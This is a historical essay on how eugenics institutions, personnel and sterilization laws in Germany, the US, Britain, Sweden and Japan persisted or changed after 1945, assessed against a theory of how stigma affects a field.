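The German Research Foundation gave Verschuer about 40,000 marks for twin research in his first three years. He found a larger source of money after 1955, when West Germany founded a ministry for atomic affairs and governments began to worry about how radiation might affect human heredity. To tell whether radiation was causing more mutations, researchers first needed to know how often mutations normally occurred. Verschuer proposed to measure this by registering hereditary disorders among the 2.2 million people of the Münster region, and the ministry funded the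 project for fifteen years. He had started in an eight-room barrack, and within about a decade he had a modern building and the leading institute of its kind in the country. The Eugenics Record Office had no other patron when Carnegie stopped funding it, but Verschuer found a ministry with a new problem that his methods could address.

### How many chairs went to former racial hygienists

Fritz Lenz had headed the Berlin institute's eugenics department, and in 1940 he advised the SS on resettling eastern Europe. He became professor of human heredity at Göttingen in November 1946. A tribunal cleared him without restrictions in 1949, based on a publication list that left out his articles in Nazi political magazines. Fischer, who had already retired, paid a fine of 300 marks and kept lecturing and publishing as an emeritus professor at Freiburg.

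Two others did not become professors of genetics. The psychiatrist Ernst Rüdin had helped draft the 1933 sterilization law. He was classed as only a nominal party member, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, and died in retirement in 1952. Robert Ritter had compiled an index of Roma and Sinti that the SS used to round people up for Auschwitz. After the war he worked as a psychiatrist for Frankfurt's public health office. A prosecutor investigated him for two years and closed the case in 1950 for lack of evidence.

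In 1960 only three West German medical faculties, at Göttingen, Kiel and Münster, had institutes of human genetics. Petermann and colleagues show that veterans of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin led all three. Their list of later appointments includes 18 universities that had a chair in the field by 1975. At least five of these (Göttingen, Kiel, Münster, Erlangen and Tübingen) had at some point given the chair to someone who had worked at the Berlin institute or run an institute of racial science before 1945. Former racial hygienists and their colleagues thus dominated the field while it was small but lost that position as it grew.

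Racial hygienists returned to universities under the same rules as other officials. Article 131 of the West German constitution allowed most officials who had passed denazification, including professors, to return to public service. *Hans Wolfgang Sachs (1912–2000)* describes Münster's institute of forensic medicine as a refuge for former SS members. *Historical analysis of the directors of university institutes of pharmacology in Germany* finds that many pharmacology professors from the Nazi period also stayed in high positions. The rehiring of racial hygienists is therefore weaker evidence of attitudes to eugenics than of how West Germany treated compromised professionals in general.

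Some universities did not reinstate their racial scientists. *Vor dem Neubeginn* (Aumüller, 2024) reports that only two members of Marburg's medical faculty failed to regain their official posts, and both had been active in racial science. One of them, Wilhelm Pfannenstiel, was also a senior SS officer who had witnessed the murder of more than 700 Jews at Belzec, so his exclusion may have had little to do with his work in racial science.

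The field remained weak even though its professors stayed. Aumüller quotes Peter Propping, later a professor of human genetics at Bonn, as judging that German human genetics was scientifically "dead" by international standards after 1945, despite or even because of the continuity of staff. The medical licensing rules of 1953 required no training in human genetics. In 1960 the German Science Council, which advises the government on universities, recommended a chair of genetics in every medical faculty. Nachtsheim replied that the country had fewer than half a dozen suitable candidates. Universities often had to appoint people from other disciplines, such as the anatomist Gerhard Wendt at Marburg.

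This shortage is better evidence of lasting damage than the fate of the established professors. Stigma may have put young scientists off, but the war, the emigration of Jewish scientists and the weak teaching of genetics could also explain the shortage. There seems to be no direct evidence of why so few students chose the field.

### What changed in the research

Race became much harder to study. UNESCO, the United Nations' scientific and cultural organization, stated in 1950 and 1951 that all living people belong to one species with a common origin. Petermann and colleagues write that German scientists could not openly continue the old debate about races, whatever they privately believed. Verschuer dropped his claim that mixing races caused degeneration, and in 1962 he publicly endorsed the Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, whose theory implied that mixing was beneficial. Verschuer's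 institute added work on radiation, animal chromosomes and genetic counselling.

Much else stayed the same. Verschuer resumed the twin studies he had begun in 1924, and in 1956 his colleague Gerhard Koch presented a follow-up of the Berlin twins to an international congress in Copenhagen. The name "racial hygiene" disappeared, but German textbooks of human genetics still had chapters on eugenics around 1960. Verschuer published the book *Eugenik* in 1966 and supported voluntary sterilization on eugenic grounds. He also sat on a Protestant committee on eugenic questions with Lothar Loeffler, a geneticist and early member of the Nazi Party.

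By the 1960s Verschuer was warning other scientists about eugenics. At a London conference in 1962, Muller, Julian Huxley and others had discussed improving humanity by genetic means. Verschuer objected that mental traits were too complex to link to single genes, and that selection required someone to decide which human beings were valuable. He never publicly admitted his part in Nazi policy.

### The next generation

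The geneticist Benno Müller-Hill reopened the subject in 1984 with *Tödliche Wissenschaft* ("Murderous Science"), after Verschuer, Fischer and Lenz had all died. Weiss (*Humangenetik und Politik als wechselseitige Ressourcen*, 2004) credits the book with making much of the later research possible. Her study came out of a programme that the Max Planck Society set up to investigate its predecessor. The American molecular biologist James Watson, who visited Berlin in 1997, thought that younger German geneticists would have had an easier time if someone had bulldozed the old institute right after the war.

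The neuropathologist Julius Hallervorden collected hundreds of brains from victims of the "euthanasia" killings and worked for the Max Planck Society after the war. Researchers in Frankfurt used his specimens until 1990, when the brains were buried in a Munich cemetery. In 2006 the German Research Foundation put up a memorial outside its main entrance, with a reproduction of one of Verschuer's wartime reports on the blood project.

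## The American and British eugenics societies after 1945

The American and British eugenics societies both outlived the war by decades. German racial hygienists had kept their careers by taking posts as human geneticists, but the societies could not do that because they existed to promote eugenics and had the word in their names. Instead, they changed their names, public demands and allies. Some of these changes began before anyone knew of the Nazi killings.

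Harry Laughlin and other leading eugenicists founded the American Eugenics Society in 1926 to educate the public. Its membership peaked at 1,260 in 1930 and had fallen below 400 by 1960, according to Arizona State University's *American Eugenics Society (1926-1972)*. In 1930 most members were wealthy people without scientific training, but by 1960 most were scientists and doctors. Without figures for the years in between, we cannot tell how much of the decline came before 1945. The usual explanation is revulsion at Nazi crimes, though the Depression began just as membership peaked and may also have contributed.

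### Frederick Osborn and the American society

Frederick Osborn, a wealthy, self-taught student of population, led the society's reform. The American Philosophical Society, which holds the eugenics society's papers, lists him as the eugenics society's secretary from 1928 to 1972. He also led the Pioneer Fund for a time. In Osborn's work, Ramsden finds disclosure and concealment, two methods that Goffman had described for managing a stigma.

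Disclosure meant admitting that earlier eugenicists had been wrong. Osborn accused them of "false science" and of putting an elitist ideology ahead of the little they knew about heredity. When someone suggested in 1943 that eugenics was declining, he replied that he welcomed the decline of any eugenics that preached the superiority of certain social classes. In 1954 he wrote that Nazi excesses had no more right to be called eugenics than the Soviet system had to be called democracy.

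Osborn and his supporters began the concealment by dropping "ugly words" such as "stigmata" and "degeneracy". In 1937 he advised eugenicists not to call themselves scientists, because it antagonized specialists, and said that the future of eugenics lay with demography, the statistical study of populations. He was reacting to the geneticists' criticism during the 1920s and 1930s, not to the Holocaust, which had not yet happened.

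Osborn's reform eugenics still included sterilization. According to *Eugenics for Democracy*, a 1940 article in *Time*, he thought doctors should sterilize the "feebleminded", which he expected to reduce their number by at least 10 per cent in a generation. He opposed compulsion for anyone else, but wanted doctors to urge sterilization on people who carried serious hereditary defects. The formula for a single recessive gene gives a reduction of almost exactly 10 per cent in one generation if 3 people in 1,000 have the condition, the frequency that the Harvard geneticist Edward East had assumed for feeblemindedness. If Osborn's estimate came from that formula, he was still relying on the single-gene theory of feeblemindedness, which critics had attacked since 1913.

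Demography let Osborn pursue eugenic aims without mentioning heredity. Surveys found that less successful people wanted contraception. Osborn and his allies assumed that social success partly reflected genetic quality, so they expected free access to birth control to raise the average quality of the next generation. A welfare programme could provide this without anyone having to call a family inferior. Frank Notestein, a demographer who later worked with Osborn, gave similar advice about population control in 1951. He thought campaigners could never promote "not having children" directly and should promote healthy mothers and children instead.

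Many demographers were trying to escape the same stigma. Kingsley Davis told readers of a 1945 volume on world population that it contained nothing on population "quality" because there was little scientific information about it. Ramsden says demographers blamed biologists for the field's eugenic past and presented their own work as objective social science. Osborn could still work with them because he accepted their priorities, putting world population growth first and hereditary quality a distant second.

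He also had influence over research funding, as a trustee of several foundations that paid for demographic research, including the Milbank Memorial Fund. In 1952 he became vice-president of the Population Council, which John D. Rockefeller 3rd had just founded to study population growth, and he was its president from 1957 to 1959. The Council gave the eugenics society an office in New York and financial support, according to the American Philosophical Society's *A Guide to the Genetics Collections at the APS*. Osborn also obtained limited funds from the Council for fellowships, conferences and training in medical genetics. The leader of the field thus helped to run one of its funders, whereas Geoffrey Miller expects respectable funders to avoid a stigmatized field.

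In a 1956 lecture, "Galton and Mid-Century Eugenics", Osborn said that "we have all but killed the eugenic movement" and that its name was in disrepute in some quarters. *Post-World War II Eugenics* (2018), an article by the Consistent Life Network, a group that opposes abortion, quotes him as adding that he still believed in Galton's dream. He was describing a loss of members and public influence, but in the next decade the society recruited more eminent scientists than it had had for years.

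### Geneticists join the society in the 1960s

The American Eugenics Society held five conferences at Princeton between 1964 and 1969, with the Population Council's support, to bring geneticists and demographers together. Several participants became leaders of the society. Theodosius Dobzhansky, one of the best-known population geneticists and a prominent opponent of racism, was a director from 1964 to 1973 and chaired the board from 1969 to 1975. Notestein and Dobzhansky's former student Richard Lewontin also joined.

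Ramsden thinks these scientists joined because the society offered a eugenics that seemed compatible with democracy. In a 1961 statement, its leaders argued that better schooling and greater social mobility would break up fixed hereditary classes. People would then rise according to their abilities and marry others of similar ability, which would change how genes were distributed in the population. Demographers reported that the more intelligent had more children among couples who planned their families, but fewer among couples who did not. On this evidence, wider use of birth control and equal opportunity would improve heredity without compulsion.

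The society also protected itself by condemning a more radical eugenicist. Hermann Muller wanted women to have children by artificial insemination with sperm from outstanding men, a plan he called "germinal choice". He thought that most mutations were harmful and that modern medicine let them accumulate. Dobzhansky answered that genetic variety helps a population adapt, and that a gene can be harmful in two copies but useful in one. Two copies of the sickle-cell gene, for example, cause a serious disease, but one copy protects against malaria. He also accused Muller of pursuing a single ideal human type, as the older eugenicists had done. The charge was effective, although Muller denied it and his biographer Elof Carlson also thought it was false.

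In 1966 the society's leaders rejected a proposed meeting on sperm banks and compulsory fertility control, in part because Osborn feared it would publicize Muller's idea. But Ramsden found that Osborn supported Muller's plan in private. In a 1968 letter, Osborn described meetings about choosing sperm donors from successful families, and wrote that there "would be no mention of 'superiority'". In Osborn's case, at least, the stigma affected his public statements more than his goals.

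The stigma also affected how colleagues remembered the members. Memoirs written after Dobzhansky died in 1975 listed his scientific associations but left out the American Eugenics Society, although he had chaired its board until that year.

### New names for the American society and its journal

The society dropped "eugenics" from its journal's name before its own. It had started *Eugenics Quarterly* in 1954 to replace *Eugenical News*. The journal became *Social Biology* in 1969 and *Biodemography and Social Biology* in 2008, according to Biodemography and Social Biology's *List of issues*. Osborn still used "eugenics" in the subtitle of his 1968 book, *The future of human heredity*.

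The American Eugenics Society became the Society for the Study of Social Biology in 1972. In its journal in 1973, it said that the new name better described what its members already studied and did not mean a change of interests or policy. It became the Society for Biodemography and Social Biology in 2008 and disbanded in 2019, though the journal continued. Its end is weak evidence about the effect of stigma, since it had dropped the word "eugenics" 47 years earlier.

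### Crypto-eugenics in Britain

The British society began in 1907 as the Eugenics Education Society and became the Eugenics Society in the mid-1920s. It had more than 1,000 members by 1914, according to *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* (Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues, 2026). Parliament defeated its bill for voluntary sterilization in 1931, and the society then gradually turned from campaigning for laws to supporting population research. Like Osborn's reforms, this change began before the war.

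Schenk and Parkes, in a 1968 history of the British society for its own journal, report that membership fell by 40 per cent after the war and that recruitment drives did not reverse the fall. *Improving the Breed*, a Time article from about 1955, describes the society as a group of 500. Its honorary secretary, the psychiatrist C. P. Blacker, recommended pursuing "eugenic ends by less obvious means", a policy he called crypto-eugenics. He said it was apparently succeeding for the American society.

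The council agreed in February 1960 to pursue crypto-eugenics "vigorously". In practice this mainly meant giving more money to the Family Planning Association, which ran birth control clinics in Britain, and to the International Planned Parenthood Federation, which promoted birth control abroad. The birth control campaigner Marie Stopes left the society her London clinic when she died in 1958, and the society owned it until 1975. Around 1960 the council also wanted a less provocative name, such as the Galton Society, but the society became the Galton Institute only in 1989. It has been the Adelphi Genetics Forum since 2021.

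The resolution is good evidence of what the society hoped to achieve, but not of the aims of the organizations it paid, which had their own reasons for offering contraception, including women's health and women's freedom to plan their families. Some opponents of birth control nonetheless cite the resolution as evidence that family planning was eugenics in disguise. The policy did not stay secret for long, since the society printed the resolution in its own journal eight years later.

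Miller expects a stigmatized industry to lose its partners, but the British society could find partners more easily because it had an endowment and wanted to give money away. Its resolution called for increasing its support for the two birth control organizations, so they were already accepting its money. The society lost members and public influence, but it could still pay others to do work that it thought would have eugenic effects.

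### Penrose removes the word at University College London

Lionel Penrose held the Galton chair of eugenics at University College London from 1945, but he had been attacking eugenics since the early 1930s. He was a Quaker and a physician, and he thought genetics should help prevent and treat disease. In 1934 he wrote that eugenics relied on prejudice and "hearsay evidence". His survey of people with mental disabilities in Colchester, published in 1938, found many causes, both genetic and environmental, whereas eugenicists had often assumed simple inheritance.

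He also liked to turn eugenic arguments around. Biologists call an organism fit if it survives and reproduces, so in 1949 he told the Eugenics Society that the poor families it worried about were fitter than the "infertile intellectuals" who looked down on them. Aylward and colleagues report that by the early 1950s the society's leaders considered his statements "just about our most serious problem".

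Penrose found the word "eugenics" embarrassing as well as unscientific, and he avoided writing letters on paper headed "Department of Eugenics". He first changed the subtitle of the laboratory's journal, the *Annals of Eugenics*, and in 1954 he renamed it the *Annals of Human Genetics*. He explained in an editorial note that the new title reflected what the journal had recently published, which was almost entirely human genetics. When he asked to have his chair renamed in 1961, he also argued that the stigma of eugenics was handicapping the science.

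The department and chair took longer to rename because Galton's bequest of 1911 had paid for them, and changing its terms raised legal and financial problems. Penrose became head of the department after J. B. S. Haldane retired in 1957, and had the support of the college's provost. By 1963 he led a Department of Human Genetics and Biometry, and his chair had become the Galton Professorship of Human Genetics.

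| Institution or journal | Name with "eugenics" | Later names |
|---|---|---|
| American society | American Eugenics Society (1926) | Society for the Study of Social Biology (1972); Society for Biodemography and Social Biology (2008–2019) |
| Its journal | *Eugenics Quarterly* (1954) | *Social Biology* (1969); *Biodemography and Social Biology* (2008) |
| British society | Eugenics Education Society (1907); Eugenics Society (mid-1920s) | Galton Institute (1989); Adelphi Genetics Forum (2021) |
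| Its journal | *Eugenics Review* (until 1968) | *Journal of Biosocial Science* (1969) |
| Galton Laboratory's journal | *Annals of Eugenics* (1925) | *Annals of Human Genetics* (1954) |
| University College London chair | Galton Professorship of Eugenics (1911) | Galton Professorship of Human Genetics (1963) |

The word "eugenics" remained in use for years after the war. In 1954, the year Penrose removed it from his journal's title, Osborn's society chose it for the title of a new journal. Some name changes also accompanied bigger changes in the work than others did. The American society said that its interests and policy had not changed. At University College London, Penrose moved the laboratory away from pedigrees and large statistical surveys and towards medical and biological experiments, and human geneticists from several continents trained there.

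### Human genetics as the successor field

In the United States, geneticists founded the American Society of Human Genetics in 1948, hoping that sound research would restore their field's credibility. The society's 2023 report, *Facing Our History*, lists nine of its presidents who had also been president or a board member of the American Eugenics Society. They were Laurence Snyder, Lee Dice, Franz Kallmann, Clarence Oliver, Claude Nash Herndon, Sheldon Reed, Clarke Fraser, Bentley Glass and Victor McKusick. Presidents served for about a year, so these nine made up roughly a third of the society's presidents in its first quarter-century. Snyder, Oliver and Glass held posts in both societies at the same time. The two societies held a joint symposium on genetics and intelligence in 1953.

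Kallmann supported compulsory sterilization of people with schizophrenia and even their healthy relatives, and Herndon took part in North Carolina's sterilization programme. But the report found no case in which the human genetics society itself had directly helped the eugenics movement, and no sign that it had tried to keep eugenicists out.

James Neel, a leading American human geneticist, refused to join the eugenics society. In a letter to Osborn of 10 December 1953, he wrote that he did not question its objectives but doubted that the time had come to act on them. He added that the word "eugenics" had "connotations with which I am not in agreement", and that he would continue his research outside the society. This is direct evidence that the label put off an important scientist. But Neel also gave a scientific reason, that too little was known, and he kept studying human heredity. He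 became president of the human genetics society in 1954.

Other scientists became more cautious about what they studied or discussed. In 1947 Dobzhansky joked to a colleague that there was nothing left but to retreat to "a good ivory tower" and come out only with great care. Geneticists said less about differences in fertility between classes and races, and demographers avoided genetics. In 1965 Lewontin and two demographers wrote that the two groups were "abysmally ignorant of each other's fields". Ramsden attributes much of this ignorance to the stigma of eugenics, which makes this one of the clearer cases of stigma slowing research. But the three were arguing for a joint training programme, so they had a reason to emphasize the gap.

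Human genetics as a whole grew, with money from sources that had little to do with eugenics. After the atomic bombings of Japan, governments wanted to know whether radiation would harm the survivors' descendants. The US Atomic Energy Commission paid for a study in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, in which Neel and his colleagues followed more than 70,000 pregnancies. Fear of radiation also helped Muller, who had discovered in the 1920s that X-rays cause mutations, argue for eugenics. In "Our Load of Mutations", his 1949 presidential address to the human genetics society, he warned that harmful mutations were accumulating and proposed that the 3 per cent of people with the most should choose not to have children.

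Medicine provided more lasting support. Large medical schools set up laboratories for genetic research, and heredity clinics advised families about their risk of having a child with a genetic disease. Researchers discovered in 1959 that people with Down syndrome have an extra chromosome, which gave doctors a reliable laboratory test for the condition. In the 1960s American states began to require newborn testing for phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder that causes severe mental disability unless the child follows a special diet. Human geneticists could now offer patients something useful, which the Eugenics Record Office had never done.

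### Relabelled eugenics or a different science

Historians disagree about whether human genetics was eugenics under another name. Donohue, in *The Bare Replacement*, argues that scientific progress after 1945 strengthened eugenics, because geneticists believed eugenics finally had a sound scientific basis. He cites unpublished lectures by Curt Stern, president of the human genetics society in 1957, and Dobzhansky's admiring preface to a book by Osborn. He also describes a 1971 conference, sponsored by the National Institutes of Health, where participants worried about people with intellectual disabilities having children. He thinks the terms they used would have fitted the 1920s.

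Aylward and colleagues also doubt that better genetics ended eugenics. They point out that the same mathematics could support either side. Reginald Punnett, a Cambridge geneticist, calculated in 1917 that preventing people with feeblemindedness from having children would take more than 250 generations to reduce its frequency from 3 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. Critics used this against eugenics, but Punnett, a eugenicist, concluded that healthy carriers had to be found too. R. A. Fisher replied in 1924 that the first few generations would bring worthwhile progress, especially since people with the condition tended to marry within the same social class. Penrose later used Fisher's statistical methods to argue that a slightly better environment could easily outweigh any genetic effect of differences in fertility.

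There is also good evidence that human genetics was a different science from eugenics. Penrose rejected the aims of eugenics as well as its name, and many of his colleagues wanted to treat disease rather than improve the population. The geneticist Michael Lerner, whom Donohue quotes, pointed out in 1968 that everyone carries several harmful mutations. Stopping all carriers from having children would therefore end the human race. Genetic counsellors increasingly advised individual families, who could decide for themselves.

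Resta and Paul explain in *The American Society of Human Genetics Struggles to Face Its Past* that the disagreement is largely about what counts as eugenics. Most human geneticists had moved away from state control of reproduction, but if eugenics includes voluntary choices that reduce the number of people born with disabilities, much of it continued in genetic counselling and prenatal testing. Until the 1980s, most studies of whether counselling worked measured its effect on clients' decisions about having children or on the number of births with disabilities. Resta and Paul criticize the human genetics society's report for claiming that public support for eugenics collapsed once people learned about Nazi crimes, since many prominent scientists defended it openly into the 1970s.

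They also object to its portrayal of Muller as simply a critic of eugenics. He attacked the movement in a 1932 paper, but in the same paper he wrote that the sterilization of "imbeciles" was "of course unquestionable", so he counts as both a eugenicist and a critic.

The evidence on whether human genetics was relabelled eugenics or a different science varies by institution. Osborn's society largely relabelled its work, as it confirmed in its statement about the new name. Penrose's laboratory moved to a different science. The American Society of Human Genetics falls between the two, since several of its leaders came from the eugenics movement but its purpose became increasingly medical. Neither reading gives Miller much support. If human genetics was relabelled eugenics, stigma changed the name without stopping the research. If it was a different science, stigma may have helped to end eugenics,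 but researchers could still study human heredity in a field with more money and better prospects.

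## Sterilization laws in the United States, Sweden and Japan

Eugenic sterilization continued for decades after the research behind it lost its reputation. Renaming a journal or a professorship did not protect patients in hospitals that could legally sterilize them. North Carolina carried out most of its sterilizations after 1945. Sweden kept its sterilization law until the end of 1975, and Japan passed a new one in 1948, when Nazi crimes were already public knowledge.

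### American sterilizations after 1945

By 1964, American doctors had sterilized 63,643 people under state laws, according to *States of Eugenics* (Wellerstein, 2011). California accounted for 20,108, followed by Virginia with 7,162 and North Carolina with 6,297. These figures are less precise than they look, because many operations probably went unreported.

Sources disagree on how many of these operations came after the war. *Eugenics and Involuntary Sterilization* (2015) puts the total at about 60,000 by the Second World War, which would leave fewer than 4,000 for the next two decades. That is hard to believe, since North Carolina and California alone performed more than 5,000 in that time. Those operations make up about 8 per cent of the national total to 1964. The true postwar share must be higher, because this count leaves out California's operations in the late 1940s and every other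 state. In 1970 states still sterilized about 400 people, according to the University of Vermont's *What Is Eugenics?*

California's law allowed hospital superintendents to sterilize patients but did not order them to, so the number of operations depended on their opinions. Leonard Stocking, who headed Agnews State Hospital until 1931, thought heredity mattered little in mental illness and sterilized few people. Some others had reasons to operate that did not depend on genetics, so geneticists' criticism had little force against them. Fred Clark of Stockton State Hospital believed that a vasectomy could improve a man's mental health. Fred Butler ran the Sonoma State Home, for people with mental disabilities, from 1918 to 1949 and oversaw more than 5,500 operations. Although he was a committed eugenicist, he said in 1930 that his staff "practically disregard" whether a condition was hereditary,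 because a feebleminded mother could rarely bring up children properly.

Sterilizations in California fell by 80 per cent between 1951 and 1952. Wellerstein found no sign that officials were thinking of Nazi Germany or of a patient's right to have children. Butler, whose institution performed 53 per cent of the state's operations by then, had retired in 1949. That year Governor Earl Warren brought in Frank Tallman from Ohio to modernize the mental hospitals. Tallman took power from the superintendents and wanted more proof of need and consent, and a 1951 law added notices, hearings and an appeal. The *Sacramento Bee* summarized the law in its smallest type. Wellerstein dates widespread horror at sterilization to the 1970s, twenty years after the state had almost stopped sterilizing patients.

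Other accounts give Nazi crimes a larger role. The University of Utah's *Utah's eugenic sterilization program* attributes the decline in many states during the 1940s and 1950s partly to the revelations from Germany and partly to advances in genetics. Lieman's *The Adapting Eugenics Movement After WWII* points out that some of the decline began earlier, because many surgeons were away in the armed forces. The Nazi example may well have influenced some states, but in the memos Wellerstein read, officials who ran the largest programme treated sterilization as out of date rather than shameful.

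### North Carolina's Eugenics Board

North Carolina sterilized about 7,600 people between 1929 and 1973, according to Kaelber's *Eugenics/Sexual Sterilizations in North Carolina*. About 70 per cent of the operations took place after the Second World War, according to an editorial that the Center for Genetics and Society republished. The programme peaked at 704 operations in the two years from 1950 to 1952. It still sterilized about 250 people in 1963 and 6 in 1973.

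In 1933 North Carolina's supreme court struck down the state's 1929 sterilization law because it lacked a proper appeals process. Legislators passed a new law the same year with provisions for notices, hearings and appeals, and created a five-member Eugenics Board to approve each operation.

The law also covered people living at home, and the state later allowed social workers to submit petitions. People outside institutions made up 23 per cent of those sterilized between 1937 and 1951, and 76 per cent between 1952 and 1966. Welfare officials saw sterilization as a way to reduce payments to poor mothers. Black people made up 23 per cent of those sterilized in the 1930s and 1940s and 64 per cent in the mid-1960s, although minorities were only a quarter of the population. After 1960 nearly all the victims were women. Elaine Riddick was 14 when doctors sterilized her in 1968, after she gave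 birth to a child conceived in rape. Her grandmother, who could not read, had signed the consent form under threat of losing her benefits.

The North Carolina Department of Natural and Cultural Resources' *Eugenics Board historical marker* (2023) acknowledges that eugenic science had lost credibility by the 1940s, but that policymakers still thought sterilization "protected" the poor and helped to break the cycle of poverty. The state had replaced an argument about heredity with one about welfare, which the discrediting of eugenic science did not affect. The private Human Betterment League of North Carolina promoted the sterilization programme from 1947, after the world had learned about the Nazi camps. Wilds (2019), in *And the North Carolina MORONS LIVED*, follows the League's history to 1988.

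### Lawsuits and federal rules in the 1970s

The American Civil Liberties Union challenged sterilization laws across the country in the 1960s and 1970s. The University of Vermont suggests that the civil rights movement, the women's movement and the study of the Holocaust may have changed public opinion more than science did. It also says that parents of disabled children played a crucial role by campaigning against the idea that their children were defective. This was the kind of moral condemnation Geoffrey Miller describes, but it came more than fifteen years after the war, and much of it concerned race, consent and disability rather than eugenics itself.

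By then federal programmes were also paying for sterilizations without consent. More than 100,000 Black, Latino and Indigenous women were sterilized this way in the 1960s and 1970s, according to The Conversation's *Forced sterilization policies in the US targeted minorities and those with disabilities*. In 1973 a federally funded clinic in Montgomery, Alabama, sterilized two Black sisters, Minnie Lee and Mary Alice Relf, aged 14 and 12. Their mother, who could not read, had marked the consent form with an X. The family sued, and in *Relf v. Weinberger* (1974) a federal judge barred the use of federal family-planning money to sterilize minors or people legally unable to consent. Federal rules issued in 1978 added a minimum age of 21 and, in most cases, a 30-day wait.

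These rules applied only to federal money and did not repeal the state laws. North Carolina renamed its board the Eugenics Commission in 1972 and gave its powers to the courts the following year. Lieman reports that 19 states still had laws in 1985 that allowed the involuntary sterilization of people with mental disabilities. Courts had upheld several such laws, citing *Buck v. Bell*, which the Supreme Court has never overturned.

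### Sweden's State Institute for Racial Biology

The Swedish parliament voted in 1921 to found a State Institute for Racial Biology, which opened in Uppsala the next year under Herman Lundborg. He travelled repeatedly to Lapland to measure and photograph people, although many doubted that this had much to do with public health. Gunnar Dahlberg, an anti-Nazi medical statistician who rejected much of racial biology, succeeded him in 1936 and moved the institute towards medical genetics and social medicine. Dahlberg later wrote one of the unenthusiastic letters about Otmar von Verschuer.

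The State Institute for Racial Biology was renamed more than twenty years after Dahlberg became its director. It became part of Uppsala University's department of medical genetics in 1958, according to the university's *Deliberate campaign behind racial biology in Uppsala* (2021), or in 1959, according to the university's *Archive and Photo Collection of the State Institute for Racial Biology*. The Swedish magazine Axess connects the renaming with similar changes abroad and observes that the word eugenics "sounded increasingly bad". Stigma is a reasonable explanation for the new name, but it can't explain the change in research, which began under Dahlberg before the war.

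That change was also incomplete. Ericsson (2021), in *What Happened to 'Race' in Race Biology?*, found that most of the institute's projects between 1936 and 1960 concerned medical genetics, but that its staff kept surveying the Swedish population by race, first with body measurements and later with blood tests. This work continued at a state institute with "racial biology" in its name for more than a decade after the war, when race had become a difficult subject in Germany.

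### Swedish sterilizations to 1975

Sweden passed sterilization laws in 1934 and 1941 with the support of nearly all parties. Doctors reported almost 63,000 operations between 1935 and 1975, 93 per cent of them on women, according to the government's report to parliament, *Redogörelse för steriliseringsfrågan i Sverige åren 1935* (2001). The annual number rose from 235 in 1935 to 800 in 1941 and about 2,000 from the late 1940s into the 1950s, according to figures that BioEdge (2025) quotes. At least four-fifths of the operations therefore took place after 1945, since only about 12,000 would have taken place by the end of that year even if the annual number had already reached 2,000 in 1942.

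Many of the later operations were voluntary, however. *Steriliseringsfrågan i Sverige 1935* (2000), the final report of a state commission (1997 års steriliseringsutredning), estimates how many people had agreed freely, based on about 1,000 case files. About half had asked for the operation themselves. Some 9 per cent had not consented, and another 24 per cent had agreed under something close to compulsion, for example because officials made sterilization a condition of an abortion or of leaving an institution. A further 10 per cent showed signs of persuasion or pressure, and the researchers could not classify the rest. Compulsion was most common in the early years. Under the current law, which requires a person's own request, Swedes had about 8,000 sterilizations a year between 1976 and 1996, so a high total alone is poor evidence of eugenics.

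The commission found no clear break in 1945. *Eugenics after the Nazis?* (Konstantopoulos, 2023) reports that leading Scandinavian scientists maintained that their countries' eugenics was fundamentally different from the Nazi kind and did not need reform. The change came in the 1950s, when consent replaced compulsion, and medical reasons and family planning replaced eugenic reasons.

Criticism within Sweden probably helped reduce sterilizations. In 1947 the parliamentary ombudsman, who investigates complaints against officials, objected that institutions were making inmates accept sterilization before they could leave, although the law required consent. In 1950 newspapers covered a scandal at one institution, Bodaborg. The commission thinks that both may have contributed to a sharp fall in sterilizations at institutions in the early 1950s. But parliament did not replace the law until 1975.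 Members proposed reforms in 1955 and again in 1960, when the sponsors included Olof Palme, the future prime minister, but the government did nothing until it set up an inquiry in 1972. The replacement passed by a large majority, with little discussion of the people the old law had harmed.

### Japan's Eugenic Protection Law, 1948 to 1996

Japan's wartime sterilization law of 1940 led to only a few hundred operations. In 1948, during the Allied occupation, parliament passed the much more effective Eugenic Protection Law, which aimed to prevent the birth of "inferior descendants" and to protect mothers' health. Konstantopoulos lists schizophrenia, epilepsy and "remarkable abnormal sexual desire" among the grounds for sterilization. Doctors also sterilized leprosy patients confined in isolated institutions, although leprosy is infectious, not hereditary.

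Japan's government acknowledges about 16,500 forced sterilizations and 8,500 with consent, according to CathNews NZ's *Japan’s top court rules eugenics law unconstitutional* (2024). The victims' lawyers say many who consented had little real choice. Nearly 60,000 women also had abortions because of hereditary illnesses, according to ABC News' *Japan's top court orders government to compensate disabled people*.

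Eugenics was still respectable in Japan after it had become an embarrassment elsewhere. As late as 1975, high-school textbooks said the government was working to improve the "genetic predisposition of the entire public", according to The Independent's *Japan’s top court declares defunct forced sterilisation law unconstitutional* (2024). The American Eugenics Society had dropped "eugenics" from its name three years earlier. Work that is stigmatized in one country can continue in another. This also matters for AI, because opinion about it differs between countries.

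Japan's Eugenic Protection Law lasted partly because it was the legal basis for most abortions in the country, so women's groups had reason to defend that part. Disabled people's organizations campaigned against the eugenic provisions. In 1994 the disability activist Yuho Asaka criticized the law at the United Nations population conference in Cairo, which drew attention to it abroad. In 1996 parliament removed the eugenic provisions and renamed it the Maternal Protection Law.

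### Exposure, apology and compensation

In the United States, Sweden and Japan, public outrage was greatest after compulsory sterilization had ended, whereas Miller expects public condemnation to come before a ban.

| Programme | People sterilized | End of the programme | Compensation laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina | About 7,600 | Last recorded operations in 1973 | 2013 |
| Sweden | Nearly 63,000, about half of them voluntarily | New law in force from 1976 | 1999 |
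| Japan | About 25,000, including 16,500 by force | Eugenic provisions repealed in 1996 | 2019 and 2024 |

In August 1997 the journalist Maciej Zaremba described the Swedish programme in the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter*. The press had already criticized the policy in the 1970s and 1980s, and the government had made its first payment to a victim in 1983, but this time the story spread around the world. The minister for health and social affairs, Margot Wallström, called the programme "nothing but barbaric", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sterilization Effort in Sweden for Racial Purposes Is Revealed*. Some reports exaggerated. The same article stated that Sweden had sterilized 60,000 women to remove "inferior" racial types, but the commission later found that about half the operations were voluntary. It found clear signs of ethnic targeting only against Travellers, perhaps 600 to 700 of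 whom officials had labelled as such in their files.

The government appointed the commission within weeks of Zaremba's articles. The disgrace led parliament to compensate victims who could no longer sue successfully because the time limits had passed. In 1999 it voted to pay each of them 175,000 kronor, then about $21,000. Almost 1,600 people had received the money by 2002, according to the Eugenics Archive. The government described the payment as mainly symbolic and said other groups could not use it as a precedent.

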